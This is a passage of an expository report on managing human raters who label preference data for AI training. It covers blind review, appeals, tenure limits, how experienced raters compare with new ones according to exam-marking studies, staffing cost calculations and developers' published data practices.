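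Blind review takes longer, so a company will probably use it on a sample. If a rater judges 100 pairs a day, a 5% sample gives about 100 blind judgments in a working month. At 70% agreement, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, which is too wide for deciding whether to dismiss a rater but narrow enough for choosing whose work to examine further.

Agreement will probably fall when blind review begins, even if the labels stay the same. The company can measure this effect by randomly assigning half the sampled pairs to the old method for the first month.

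### Changing reviewers across teams

Blind review alone won't stop Marta from learning her reviewer's taste, because the same person still decides whether she passes. The company should draw a reviewer at random for each sampled pair and not tell the rater who it was. If five reviewers have unrelated tastes, the average of their tastes varies 45% as much as a single reviewer's taste (1/√5), so Marta has less to copy, though she can still learn any taste that all five share.

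Using several reviewers at once would be more effective than giving each team a new reviewer every month. With monthly rotation, raters could adapt to each reviewer in turn, and the dataset would then change whenever the reviewer did.

Different reviewers will sometimes give raters contradictory corrections. This is frustrating, but it shows the company where its policy is unclear, which a single reviewer's consistency would have hidden.

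Raters still need someone who knows them and answers their questions. The IBM results suggest that this is valuable, so each team should keep a coach who has no say over its members' pay or dismissal. The company should also mix raters from different teams in training sessions, because Baird and colleagues found that teams differed even when their ratings were compared with marks that no supervisor had set.

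### Reasons for corrections

A reviewer who changes a label should have to name the rule behind the change, or state that no rule applies. Marta's reviewer would look for a rule against opening with a safety warning and would not find one. The company would then not count the correction against her, and the policy's owner would decide whether to add a rule. If they added one, every rater would get it on the same day, with examples.

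The company can also count how many corrections each reviewer makes without citing a written rule. A reviewer who often does this, especially on the same subject, is probably teaching raters their personal preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends replacing broad criteria such as "high quality" with separate ones, such as accuracy and completeness, and telling raters how to weigh them. This would make it easier for reviewers to give a precise reason for a correction. The paper also recommends interviewing raters about how they understand each criterion, which could uncover unwritten rules they have picked up from corrections.

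Raters can also explain their choices, as they did for *Community Alignment*, a public preference dataset. Auditors graded the explanations as high, medium or low quality. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a group of tasks could leave the training phase only if at least 85% of the explanations earned a medium or high grade. After that phase, raters explained 28% of their choices, and the project removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed its checks.

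When auditors grade raters' explanations, two raters can choose different answers and both pass. But an auditor may still find a reason more convincing when it supports the answer they prefer. To check for this, the company can have some auditors grade explanations before seeing the answers being compared, and others afterwards.

Each auditor can also record their own choice, and the grades they give to explanations supporting that choice can then be compared with the grades they give to explanations opposing it.

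### A protected route for disagreement

Discussion is a risky way to settle disputes between raters if one of them has more influence. In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, a rater of Google's AI products says that in meetings where two raters had to resolve their differences, the more domineering one bullied the other into changing their answers. Researchers say that working together in this way can improve accuracy, but the sociologist Antonio Casilli comments that people with more cultural capital, such as education, or greater motivation may sway the group's decision. Having a third person judge independently and in writing avoids this problem.

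A rater who disagrees with a correction should be able to appeal to someone outside the team, who sees the pair, both choices and both reasons, but no names. The rater should keep their pay while the appeal is open, and losing the appeal should not affect their record. If the appeal exposes a gap in the policy, the company should send the answer to all raters. The company should also let raters mark a pair as too close to call, within limits, so that they don't have to guess what the reviewer would say.

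Raters may disagree with a correction and still not appeal it. On one project that Miceli and colleagues observed, workers sorted photographs of faces by race, sex and age group, and the manager took the lack of questions to mean that the work was easy. To find out whether raters feel free to object, the company can tell everyone that it sometimes sends deliberately wrong corrections, then send each rater a few on retired anchor items. These corrections must not affect pay, and the company should withdraw them within a day or two. If hardly anyone objects, raters are probably accepting wrong corrections on ordinary pairs as well.

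Many companies would have to arrange all this through a vendor. Anthropic's description of its data work for Claude 3, which *Decoding Alignment* quotes, says that outside platforms are responsible for engaging and managing the workers. A company that uses a vendor should write blind review and the right of appeal into the contract, and ask for every original label, correction and reason. If it receives only the final labels and an agreement figure, it can't tell whether the vendor's raters have learned its policy or their reviewers' tastes.

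## Comparing experienced raters with new ones

In exam marking, trained newcomers usually become about as accurate as experienced raters within weeks or months, and further experience adds little. Interruptions may matter more, since raters who skip sessions or come back after a gap tend to be less consistent or less accurate. A company's longest-serving raters therefore aren't necessarily its best, and sending them away for a few months may not refresh them. Most of this evidence comes from people scoring essays or recorded speech against written criteria, which is closer to scoring outputs one at a time than to choosing between two.

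### The case for keeping experienced raters

Experienced raters know how the rules apply to awkward cases. Suppose that in April two raters disagreed about whether an answer on freezing rice has to give a storage time, and the policy's owner decided that omitting it is only a minor fault. Those two raters will remember the decision, but a rater who joins in August will know about it only if someone wrote it down. New raters also produce more work that the company can't use. The BeaverTails researchers rejected every batch they inspected in the first two weeks.

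Practice makes raters faster too. The image checkers in Hata and colleagues' study cut their time per item by about a quarter without losing accuracy, which gives a company paying by the hour about a third more judgments for the same money. The gain is probably smaller for preference labels, because practice doesn't much shorten the time needed to read two long answers carefully.

The company also knows more about the people it already employs. If a rater is right 85% of the time, a score from a 20-question entry test has a standard error of about eight points, while a score from 500 anchor items has one of 1.6. Suppose that raters' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of five points. The best estimate of how far a rater is above average is then the observed lead multiplied by

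5² / (5² + standard error²)

An applicant who scores ten points above average on the entry test is probably only about three points better than average, while an experienced rater with the same lead over 500 anchors is probably about nine points better. A company that replaces its ten best raters with the ten best applicants is therefore likely to lose accuracy, even if both groups had the same scores.

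### The case for replacing them

New raters haven't had time to pick up a project's shortcuts or its reviewers' tastes. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* describes research by Joe and colleagues in which inexperienced raters paid less attention to the scoring criteria over time and more to features the criteria didn't mention, such as whether a speaker used note cards. This is the closest the marking research comes to showing that raters rely more on a shortcut as they gain experience. But these raters were inexperienced to begin with, so the habit may form early, and replacing raters could restart the process.

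Replacement also brings in more people's views. In the WebGPT project, five of the 56 contractors supplied about half the data. The effective number of raters is

1 / (sum of each rater's squared share of the labels)

If the five contributed equally and the other 51 shared the rest of the work equally, the project's 56 contractors represented the range of people's tastes about as well as 18 who had all done the same amount of work.

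Suppose that raters differ in how often they prefer an answer that opens with a safety warning, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 50 raters, the project's average has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the company replaces all 50 halfway through the year, the standard error falls to 2.0 because 100 different people have supplied labels. The company would get the same benefit by hiring 100 raters at the start and giving each of them half the hours. Replacing raters also doesn't add people from groups that the company's recruiters never reach.

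Depending on a few raters is also risky because one of them may leave. If a rater who supplies a tenth of the labels chooses the longer output 70% of the time and everyone else chooses it 55% of the time, her departure lowers the project's average from 56.5% to 55%. Limiting each rater's share of the work would reduce this risk without removing anyone.

### How quickly new raters catch up

Davis (2014), in *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment*, had 20 experienced English teachers score recorded answers from the TOEFL test in four sessions of 100 answers each, over about three weeks. In the first session they had no training or written criteria, only examples of scored answers, yet their severity and consistency were already typical of working raters. Training then brought their scores closer to one another's and to the reference scores. Further practice changed little,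 although accuracy kept rising slowly.

These teachers had judged students' English for years, so a new preference rater with no relevant background would probably start lower. The more accurate and consistent raters also looked back at the scored examples more often and took longer to decide. Careful people may just do both, but keeping a few judged examples on screen takes little effort and is worth trying. Davis suggests that practice without guidance may do little for raters who have reached a reasonable standard, so there is reason to doubt that a second year on a project improves a rater much more than the first month did.

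Earlier work by Lim and Weigle, which Davis cites, found that essay raters scored more consistently as they gained experience, but their scores did not necessarily move closer to those of other raters. When Lim followed 11 raters through months of live scoring, some newcomers were unusually harsh, lenient or inconsistent at first, but these differences disappeared in later months. With only 11 raters, a small lasting difference would have been easy to miss.

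New raters do not always improve steadily. *How do raters learn to rate?* (2023) tracked 30 novices, in three groups, through four rounds of a semester-long certification programme for scoring English placement essays at an American university. All three groups improved in three uneven stages. The researchers compare this to learning a language, in which performance can dip before it improves. Children, for example, often say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. A new rater might likewise do well by imitating the examples, get worse when she first tries to apply the criteria herself, and then recover. A company that dismisses newcomers after one bad week could lose people who were about to improve.

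Choi and Wolfe (2020), in *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training*, also tracked new essay raters. On average, accuracy rose with experience, but some raters improved much more than others. An extra training session with a mentor raised accuracy by about 6% on the calibration essays, which raters must score well enough before they can start work. It made less difference on the monitoring essays mixed in with live work.

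The researchers attribute this difference to the calibration test, which had already screened out raters who weren't ready. Suppose that 70% of raters pass the test without extra training and 85% pass with it, and that those who pass get 80% of the monitoring essays right in both cases. The monitoring scores would show no benefit from the training, but the company would have more raters available. A company that compares new and experienced raters only on live items can likewise miss a disadvantage of relying on newcomers, because those who failed the test never appear in the figures.

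### Whether experience makes raters more accurate

The largest study here, *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), found no benefit from experience. It examined short written answers from American school tests, which 1,329 raters scored from 0 to 2. About 5% of the answers they saw were hidden items with expert scores, which allowed 644,670 comparisons between raters and experts. Their scores differed by about 0.16 points on average. Raters who had worked on at least nine scoring projects were no more accurate than those who had worked on fewer than four, and neither a higher degree nor a current teaching job made a difference to accuracy.

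Performance on the entry test did predict accuracy. To qualify, raters had to match the experts on at least 70% of the answers in one of two sets of ten, and a set didn't count if they gave a 0 where the experts gave a 2, or the reverse. Some raters made such a mistake and then qualified on the other set. Their average error in live scoring was 0.02 points larger than that of comparable colleagues, a difference of about an eighth of the overall average error. That is small, but larger than any difference predicted by a rater's years in the job.

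The study measured experience by the number of previous projects, not by time on the current one. On average, raters were only about 16 days into the project when they gave a score, so the finding that accuracy didn't change over time is weak evidence about a rater in her tenth month. The comparison also leaves out applicants who failed the entry test, and experienced raters who did badly had probably stopped getting work. A company can therefore use the results to judge what to expect from qualified newcomers, but not from everyone it might recruit. The research came from within Measurement Incorporated, which has an interest in finding its raters reliable.

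Differences between the answers being scored accounted for 22% of the variation in rater error, and differences between raters accounted for 3%. If the same is true of preference labels, a company should spend more of its budget for extra checks on second judgments of difficult pairs than on finding ideal raters.

Evidence from English exams is similar. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) compared novices, experienced raters and team leaders marking an English essay. According to the 2022 study's literature review, the three groups were about equally accurate overall and changed in similar ways over time, though individuals' accuracy varied significantly.

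Subject knowledge may matter more than time spent rating. The same review describes work by Meadows and Billington in which experienced raters were slightly more consistent than people who had neither subject knowledge nor teaching experience. It also describes a study by Suto and colleagues of a biology exam, in which the link between education and accuracy depended on how demanding the answers were to mark. A chemist who joined last week may therefore judge two answers about a reaction better than a generalist who has been on the project for a year.

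Experience looks more valuable among crowd workers. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk to decide whether a text was factually consistent with its source, with three workers on each of 400 examples. Those who labelled more examples were more accurate. This task is closer to preference labelling than essay marking is, because careful preference raters also check answers against sources.

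Nahum and colleagues give two possible explanations. Workers may have learned from practice, or those who read the instructions carefully and were good at the task may have been more likely to continue. Comparing the same workers' early and late labels would distinguish between these explanations.

Selection could also explain why experience seems to matter on Mechanical Turk but not in school testing. The crowd workers had to meet only minimal requirements, and their agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.07. The school test raters had all finished training and passed a test. If screening removes poor raters before the work starts, those who remain after several months are no longer a better-selected group than the newcomers.

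### A panel that stayed together for years

In 2010, Norway set up a national panel of teachers to score pupils' writing, hoping they would gradually develop a shared standard. The panel grew to about 80 people, who met seven times in the first two years and twice a year after that. At each meeting they attended lectures on the criteria, studied example texts and scored in pairs, changing partners so that no pair could develop its own habits. Skar and Jølle (2017), in *Teachers as raters*, tested whether this had worked by having eight randomly chosen members score the same 50 texts.

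The researchers measured reliability, which is roughly the share of the variation in one rater's scores that comes from real differences between texts. Reliability was 0.46 in 2010 and 0.61 five years later, still below the usual minimum of 0.70. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because the 2010 calculation counted differences in severity as error and the later one, which measured consistency, did not. The later figure also came from different raters and texts.

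Getting a second opinion would have helped about as much. The reliability of an average of n raters is

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one rater. Two raters in 2010 would have reached 0.63, slightly more than one rater did after the panel had been running for five years. A second rater doesn't remove a bias that both people share, but neither does a long series of meetings, necessarily.

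The results for the eight raters, set against their time on the panel, do suggest some benefit from staying.

| Years on the panel | Years of teaching or related work | Exact agreement with the other raters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 | 45.8% |
| 5 | 20 | 47.4% |
| 5 | 39 | 47.6% |
| 5 | 25 | 45.6% |
| 4 | 18 | 45.0% |
| 2 | 11 | 44.1% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 40.3% |
| 2 | 16 | 41.5% |

All five of the longer-serving raters agreed with their colleagues more often than any of the three newer ones, who had joined two years earlier. If time on the panel made no difference, chance would separate the groups this completely, in one direction or the other, about 4% of the time. But the newer raters had also taught for fewer years, so time on the panel may not be the cause. The longer-serving raters were also the majority, so a standard they shared would have raised their agreement rates more than the newcomers'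 rates. Two of the longer-serving raters also gave mostly middling scores, which makes exact matches more likely.

The raters still differed in severity after years on the panel. The harshest had served for five years and the most lenient for four, and they differed by almost half a point on a five-point scale. In interviews, the most lenient rater said that she often disagreed with the official scores for the example texts, sometimes by two points. Another disagreed with some of the examples and didn't always follow them. The Norwegian results suggest that keeping the same raters for years may not give a company a shared standard. They are more encouraging for a company that wants to preserve different tastes, since years of joint training did not remove those differences.

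### How long a rater's record stays useful

Knowing a rater's record is more useful when the rater is stable. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed a large group of raters on the writing paper of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. It used one measure of severity and two of consistency, and found that individual raters' results were not stable from one exam to the next. Predicting a rater's behaviour from past results was difficult, though not impossible.

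In the earlier example, a rater who led the average by ten points over 500 anchors was probably about nine points better than average. If true accuracy this year correlates at only 0.5 with true accuracy last year, last year's lead now predicts an advantage of 4.5 points. That is still more than the three points expected of an applicant with the same lead on the entry test, but the gap has shrunk from six points to 1.5. A company should therefore give most weight to recent anchor scores when it decides whom to keep.

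Hata and colleagues found much more stability. Workers' performance on their first few tasks predicted their performance on the last ones fairly well. But their image workers did one kind of job continuously, while the exam raters came back for each new exam, with new questions and partly new colleagues. A preference project with weekly batches looks more like the image job in its schedule, but its judgments look closer in difficulty to exam rating.

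The group's characteristics also became more stable when most of the exam raters returned. When few returned and many newcomers arrived, which the researchers called a "cultural shock", past results became less useful for predicting new ones. The researchers didn't assign turnover at random, so something else, such as pay or management, might have changed in the years when many raters left. The finding is still a reason not to replace a whole team at once, because the company would then have neither reliable records nor enough experienced raters to compare the new ones with.

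A stable group of raters isn't necessarily accurate. If all of Marta's colleagues have learned to reward length, a few newcomers who disagree will look unstable.

### What happens when raters leave and come back

Rotation can mean replacing raters with new people or moving the same people off a project and back again. The marking studies suggest these have different risks. In *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal*, Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou (2024) followed 104 raters of a Finnish speaking test over 45 sessions between 2009 and 2019, covering 59,899 candidates. Raters became slightly more lenient with experience, and how much depended on the type of experience. Those who skipped sessions were more likely to become inconsistent.

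The leniency would make little difference to pairwise labels. Inconsistency is a bigger problem for them because it acts like random error, and it may be worse on close pairs where a rater has to remember the exact rules.

There were about four sessions a year, so raters who missed one went roughly six months without rating instead of three. A six-month gap is far longer than most breaks from a preference project. Raters who skip sessions may also be busier or less interested in the work, so they might have become inconsistent even if they had attended.

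*Experienced but detached from reality* (2023) found a similar pattern among 18 raters of an English writing exam. Those who had disengaged from the group of active raters were more likely to give unreliable scores, however much experience they had. Because the study was small and didn't assign raters at random, it can't show that disengagement caused the unreliable scores. It does suggest that a company should look at when a rater last worked on the project as well as her total time on it.

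Shorter gaps can matter too. In *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018) studied essay raters for the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants. In live scoring, raters were less accurate when more days had passed since their last session. The researchers relate this result to how people retain knowledge and skills. Forgetting is a plausible explanation, since a rater who has been away may remember roughly what a good answer looks like but not where the boundary between two scores lies.

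A week off can restore a tired rater's attention, but it can also make her forget some of the rules. This complicates the test of rest described earlier. Suppose her accuracy was 78% before the break, 80% on her first day back and 84% by the end of that week. A company that tested her only on the first day would conclude that the break raised her accuracy by two points instead of six. It should test the rested raters again after a few days, along with the raters who didn't take a break.

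A short calibration test before raters return to live work may limit drift. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, describe calibration as a form of quality control that helps to prevent drift. A company can check how well the test works for preference raters by giving it to a random half of returning raters and comparing both halves' anchor scores over the following days.

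The table compares a rater who stays, one who returns after three months away, and a new one.

| | Stays | Returns after three months | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the established rules | Yes | Mostly, but may have forgotten details | After training |
| Knows recent changes to the rules | Yes | No, unless retrained | Yes, if the training is current |
| May have habits from the project | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
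| Has a record of past accuracy | Recent | At least three months old | Entry test only |

A returning rater can apply an outdated rule that a new rater never learned. If the company decided in June that raters should no longer mark down answers for leaving out a storage time, a new rater learns only the current rule, but Marta, back in August after three months away, may confidently apply the old one. She needs the same training on current rules as a newcomer, despite her experience.

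Time away has also not been shown to remove acquired habits. A rater who has learned to choose the longer answer may still do so after three months on another labelling project, especially if the shortcut works there too. These studies measured severity, consistency and accuracy, and did not test whether a break removes a shortcut. New raters are the safer choice if a company wants judgments free of habits learned on the project. Short breaks followed by a calibration test make more sense if it only wants to rest its current raters.

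### What random assignment would add

Length of service wasn't randomly assigned in any of these marking studies, so its effect can't be separated from people's reasons for staying or leaving. The studies also compared raters mainly with expert scores or with one another. When preference labels are meant to record people's tastes, there may be no expert score, and an experienced rater who moves closer to the experts could be a less useful guide to what ordinary users want.

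Skill at scoring may not fully carry over to comparing. In a second experiment, Davis played raters pairs of spoken answers and asked whether the two deserved the same score. The raters were worse at telling the answers apart than when they scored each one separately, and many found it hard to remember the first answer while listening to the second. Preference raters can reread written answers, so they should have less difficulty, but comparing two long outputs still strains memory somewhat. Practice might help with this more than with scoring single essays. If so, the marking studies would understate the value of experience.

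A company could find out by extending the random assignment of start dates described earlier. It would recruit raters and randomly divide them into three groups. The first would work on the project for six months. The second would work on it for three months, spend the next three on an unrelated project, and then return. The third would start at the end of the six months. All three groups would then receive the same training on current rules and judge the same new pairs in the same weeks, including anchors and pairs that differ only in length or tone.

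Comparing the first group with the third would show the effect of continuous service, and comparing the first with the second would show the effect of an interruption. If raters' true accuracy has a standard deviation of five points and each rater judges 100 anchors, the company would need nearly 70 raters in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 85% and 82% accuracy. It would need more at the start to allow for people who leave. Few projects are that large, but vendors that supply thousands of raters to several AI companies could run the experiment.

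## Choosing tenure limits and planning replacements

A company should set a tenure limit only if it has measured a lasting fall in its raters' accuracy or a growing shared bias. Until then, it is better to keep a stable pool and check it against a small panel of new raters, which costs little and would show whether a limit is necessary. A company that does replace raters should replace a few each month, because changing the whole team at once lowers accuracy and leaves nobody to compare the newcomers with.

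### Four staffing plans

| Plan | Main cost | What it protects against | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable pool | Little hiring, but the company depends on a few people | Loss of skill and of unwritten knowledge about awkward cases | Raters' shared habits grow and nobody notices |
| Fixed tenure limit | Hiring and training a full team every term | Habits that grow with long service | Good raters leave along with poor ones, all in the same month if they started together |
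| Staggered replacement of a share each month | As many hires as a fixed limit of the same length, and constant training | Long-service habits, without a sudden fall in accuracy | Newcomers pick up the habits of the colleagues who train them |
| Stable pool with a panel of new raters | A few extra hires, and paying twice for some labels | Changes in the pool that its own agreement figures hide | A small panel misses moderate changes, or managers ignore its results |

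In the fourth plan, the company recruits perhaps 12 new raters every six months. After training, they judge a sample of the pool's recent pairs, plus pairs that differ only in length or tone. If each rater judges 50 pairs at three minutes a pair, the work takes about 30 hours in total. The new raters can then fill vacancies in the pool, so the company would have needed to hire some of them anyway.

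*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose labels trained it, because a good result may show only that the model has learned to satisfy them. This is why an outside panel is useful. New raters from the same vendor only partly solve the problem, since they may already share the existing raters' preferences when they start.

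A panel of twelve people also gives imprecise results. If one rater's judgments are as correlated as assumed earlier, a comparison between the panel and a pool of 96 raters has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Combining four panels reduces it to about five, provided the company recruits similar people each time.

### Finding the best term

Suppose a new rater's accuracy is 74% in the first month, 80% in the second and 84% in the third, then falls by 0.5 percentage points a month. A short limit removes raters soon after they have learned the task, while a long one keeps them after their accuracy has declined. The table shows average accuracy over a rater's term for this rate of decline and two slower ones.

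| Tenure limit | Falls 0.5 points a month | Falls 0.1 points a month | No fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 81.2% | 81.6% | 81.7% |
| 8 months | 81.3% | 82.1% | 82.3% |
| 12 months | 81.0% | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| 17 months | 80.1% | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| 24 months | 78.6% | 82.5% | 83.4% |

The best tenure limit is eight months if accuracy falls at the steeper rate and 17 months at the slower rate. If accuracy doesn't fall, the average keeps rising towards 84% as the limit gets longer, so there is no best limit.

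In general, a company should replace a rater when their expected accuracy for the next month falls below their average so far, because another month would then lower the average. In the first column, the eighth month's 81.5% is slightly above the average of the first seven, so the company should keep the rater for that month. The ninth month's 81.0% is below the eight-month average of 81.3%, so the company should replace the rater before the ninth month begins.

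Marta has to be compared with a replacement's full term because the replacement will also go through two weak months. A manager who compared her with a newcomer's first month would keep her for 23 months, and one who compared her with a rater at the 84% peak would replace her after three months.

The table also shows that the exact limit matters less than it seems. A 12-month limit is at most 0.4 points worse than the best choice, whichever fall is right. A 17-month limit is 1.2 points worse if the fall is 0.5.

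A tenure limit can easily be worse than none. On a two-year project with 96 raters, an eight-month limit requires 288 hires instead of 96. The limit raises average accuracy from 78.6% to 81.3% with the steeper fall, but lowers it from 82.5% to 82.1% with the slower one, in which case the company would pay for 192 extra hires and get slightly worse labels. The steeper fall is probably pessimistic, since the image workers in Hata and colleagues' study lost at most 1.3 points between the start and end of their time on the job.

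If all 96 raters reach an eight-month limit together, the team's accuracy drops from 81.5% to 74% in one month. Replacing 12 a month keeps it at about 81.3%. A team that started together can switch to this schedule by replacing 12 of its original members at the end of each month from the fifth to the twelfth.

The longest-serving raters should normally leave first. If the company instead picks 12 people at random each month, some leave just after they have learned the job and others stay for two years. Average accuracy is then only 79.6%, although the company hires just as many people.

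These calculations treat all raters as alike and measure tenure in months. If some raters judge 100 pairs a day and others five, a limit on the number of items may make more sense, provided the decline comes from practice rather than time. The rule can also apply to individual raters, but one month's anchor score is too imprecise to use alone.

### Hiring costs and shared habits

Every replacement costs money for recruitment, screening, paid training and reviewers' time. To weigh that cost against accuracy, the company needs to put a price on accuracy. When errors are random, the number of labels needed to tell a preference from an even split is roughly inversely proportional to the square of accuracy's distance from 50%. A rise from 81% to 82% therefore makes each label worth about (32/31)², or 1.07, of the old ones. For a rater who costs $3,000 a month, that point of accuracy is worth about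 $200 a month.

The company then chooses the term that gives the highest value of

average accuracy − hiring cost / ($200 × months in the term)

| Cost of hiring one replacement | Best term, 0.5-point fall | Best term, 0.1-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 months | 17 months |
| $2,000 | 10 months | 22 months |
| $4,000 | 12 months | 26 months |
| $8,000 | 15 months | 33 months |

The hiring cost should not include the newcomer's weaker labels, because the average already counts them.

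A bias that raters share can justify a shorter term even if it barely changes their measured accuracy. Suppose raters are right on 84% of anchor items, the longer output is better in half of those items, and all the raters then develop the 0.3 preference for length used earlier. Accuracy rises to about 88% where the longer output is better and falls to about 80% where it is worse. Overall accuracy drops by only 0.4 points, even though raters now choose the longer of two equally good outputs 57% of the time.

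The company therefore has to measure the habit separately and decide how much it matters. Suppose measured accuracy falls by 0.1 points a month, and the company judges the growing bias to be as harmful as losing another 0.4 points a month. The total is then 0.5 points a month, and the best term drops from 17 months to eight, not counting hiring costs. No formula gives the figure for that harm, because it depends on how strongly training amplifies the bias. The $200 figure doesn't help either, because buying more labels can't remove a shared error.

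Even the shorter term would only reduce the habit. In the earlier example, new raters chose the longer of two padded outputs 55% of the time, and the log-odds of that choice rose by about 0.05 a month. With staggered replacement, the team would choose it about 60% of the time under an eight-month limit and 65% under a 17-month one. If raters learn the habit from reviewers or pay rules within weeks, a limit would barely help, and the company should change the review process first.

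### Handing work from one cohort to the next

New raters should start before the old ones leave, so the company can compare them on the same work. In the invented example, newcomers need two months to become fully accurate, so two months is a reasonable overlap. Staggered replacement provides this overlap at no extra cost, because 84 of the 96 raters stay each month. A company that replaces everyone together would pay two teams for those two months.

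*Rating, Judges and Fairness* (Linacre, 1998) describes two ways to link judges so that an analyst can measure and adjust for differences in their leniency. All the judges can rate some of the same items, or the organiser can rotate the pairings of judges. A company can do both by having all incoming and outgoing raters judge the same hidden set of anchors and recent pairs, and by giving each newcomer a different experienced partner every week for ordinary items that two people judge independently.

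Rotation works because two raters can be compared through a third who has scored outputs in common with each of them. Suppose Marta is leaving, and her severity is 0.4 higher than Ben's on the outputs they both scored. Aisha, who has just joined, is 0.1 harsher than Ben on the outputs she shared with him. Marta is then about 0.3 harsher than Aisha, though they never scored the same output. If each comparison with Ben has a standard error of 0.2, the combined one has an error of about 0.28, so each newcomer needs several partners. If old and new raters never shared outputs, the analyst couldn't tell whether a gap between the two groups came from their severity or from the outputs they scored. According to Linacre, the fallback is to assign the work at random, so that everyone's share is equivalent on average.

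The same method works for pairwise choices if the company compares how strongly raters favour longer or more confident-sounding responses, rather than how severe they are, because a rater's general severity affects both responses equally.

Raters paired during a hand-over should not see each other's answers or lose pay for disagreeing. Linacre describes paired marking in which a third judge settled any gap of more than one point, and judges who disagreed too often could lose their place. This encouraged judges to avoid extreme scores when in doubt, which made the scores look more reliable without making them better. Similar pressure in a hand-over would teach newcomers the departing raters' habits, even though the company may be replacing people to get rid of those habits. Newcomers should learn how the team decided past awkward cases from a dated list of written rulings rather than from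 a colleague's advice.

Returning raters need the retraining and calibration test described earlier. According to a 2019 New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald, Google limited contractors to two years on a project. Some who labelled language data for its speech-recognition project Pygmalion returned to a similar role after a six-month break. The report doesn't suggest that Google set the limit to protect its labels, or describe what happened to their quality.

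When a rater returns from a break, their tenure should resume where it stopped unless tests show that the break removed old habits. If tenure restarted automatically, someone who had worked eight months and taken six off would count as new even if they still used all the same shortcuts.

### A trial of retention against replacement

The randomised comparison described earlier would isolate the effect of long service. But a company choosing a staffing plan needs to know whether replacing raters produces better labels after counting the newcomers' mistakes. It can find out by randomly assigning jobs, rather than raters, to a policy of replacing raters or a policy of keeping them.

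Suppose 220 raters are nearing the end of their eighth month. The company randomly selects 110 of their jobs to stay with the current rater and gives the other 110 to new raters. Both groups receive pairs drawn at random from the same pool, with the same instructions and the same mix of reviewers. Each job's labels count towards its original group, even if the rater later changes. If a retained rater resigns, the replacement's labels still count towards the retention group, because resignations and the hires that follow are among the results of retaining raters.

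The trial should last a full term. With the steeper fall, the retained raters average 79.3% over the next eight months and the replacements 81.3%. But after two months, the replacements average only 77.0%, compared with 80.8% for the retained raters. Their running average doesn't overtake until the fourth month, so a company that stopped before then would choose the wrong plan. With the slower fall, retaining raters gives an average about one point higher over the full eight months.

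The first measure is accuracy against reference answers. If true accuracy varies between raters with a standard deviation of five points and each job includes 50 anchors a month, the trial needs about 107 jobs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the two-point difference. Detecting a one-point difference would take more than 400 per group. Liu and colleagues propose checking raters' self-consistency instead of comparing them with experts. Hidden repeats are a useful addition, but they can't decide this trial, because a rater who always picks the longer output is perfectly consistent even when that output is worse.

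The second measure compares reward models trained on each group's labels, which can reveal a shared bias that reference answers miss. The company trains the models from the same starting point on the same pairs, then has them score padded and plain versions of the same answers. If the model trained on retained raters' labels favors padding more than the other model does, it probably learned that preference from their labels.

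*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes an experiment that offers a partial template for comparing groups of raters. The researchers divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the labels of four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. A reward model is therefore better at predicting the raters whose labels it was trained on, so a fair comparison of two groups has to test both groups' models on labels from a third.

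InstructGPT's researchers also trained each model with three random seeds, which shows how much results vary between training runs but not how much they depend on which raters are in a group. To estimate that, the company can split each group's raters into five random subgroups and train a model on each subgroup's labels. To compare label quality, it should train on equal numbers of labels, then repeat the training with as many labels as each group produced for the same money. Experienced raters may do better in the second comparison because they work faster.

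Raters who lose their place by lottery should get other work at the same pay. Otherwise, the company would take away their income to answer its own research question.

### What developers have disclosed

Developers have published more detail about when they collected preference labels than about how long their raters stayed. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers warned that raters' criteria might drift as new people joined and existing ones did more of the task. They therefore included comparisons between summaries from a fixed early model and human-written reference summaries in most batches, and tracked how often raters preferred each kind.

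This check was sensible and took little work. That figure could change because existing raters change or because new ones join, so a company that copies the method should calculate it separately for each cohort. With 200 such comparisons in a batch, the margin of error is about seven points, so small changes would show up only over several batches.

The separate group of InstructGPT raters, hired from the same vendors but without the screening test, produced none of the training data. They also strongly preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's, which is good evidence that the model had not merely learned the tastes of about 40 people. This group resembles the panel of new raters in the fourth plan, but the team used it to evaluate the model, not to look for drift. A disagreement between the two groups would have been hard to interpret, because they differed in screening as well as in experience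 of the project.

For Llama 2, Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each weekly batch to test its reward models. These test labels came from the same workforce in the same weeks as the training labels, so any habit the raters shared would appear in both, and a reward model that had learned it would score well.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar process, with six rounds of training that each used new preference labels. The team gave raters feedback and made the prompts harder as the model improved. The reward model was trained on all the labels collected so far, while DPO, which trains the language model directly on preferences, used only the latest batches. If every round were the same size and raters drifted only in the sixth, drifted labels would make up about a sixth of the reward model's data but possibly all of the data for DPO. Using only recent labels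 keeps the training data relevant to the current model but offers less protection against a recent change in the raters.

Later disclosures give less detail. According to *Decoding Alignment*, Meta says in its 2025 model card for Llama 4 only that it used classifiers based on language models to help select high-quality prompts and responses. Outsiders can't tell from this whether a change in the labels came from the raters or the filter.

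### Layoffs and cancelled contracts

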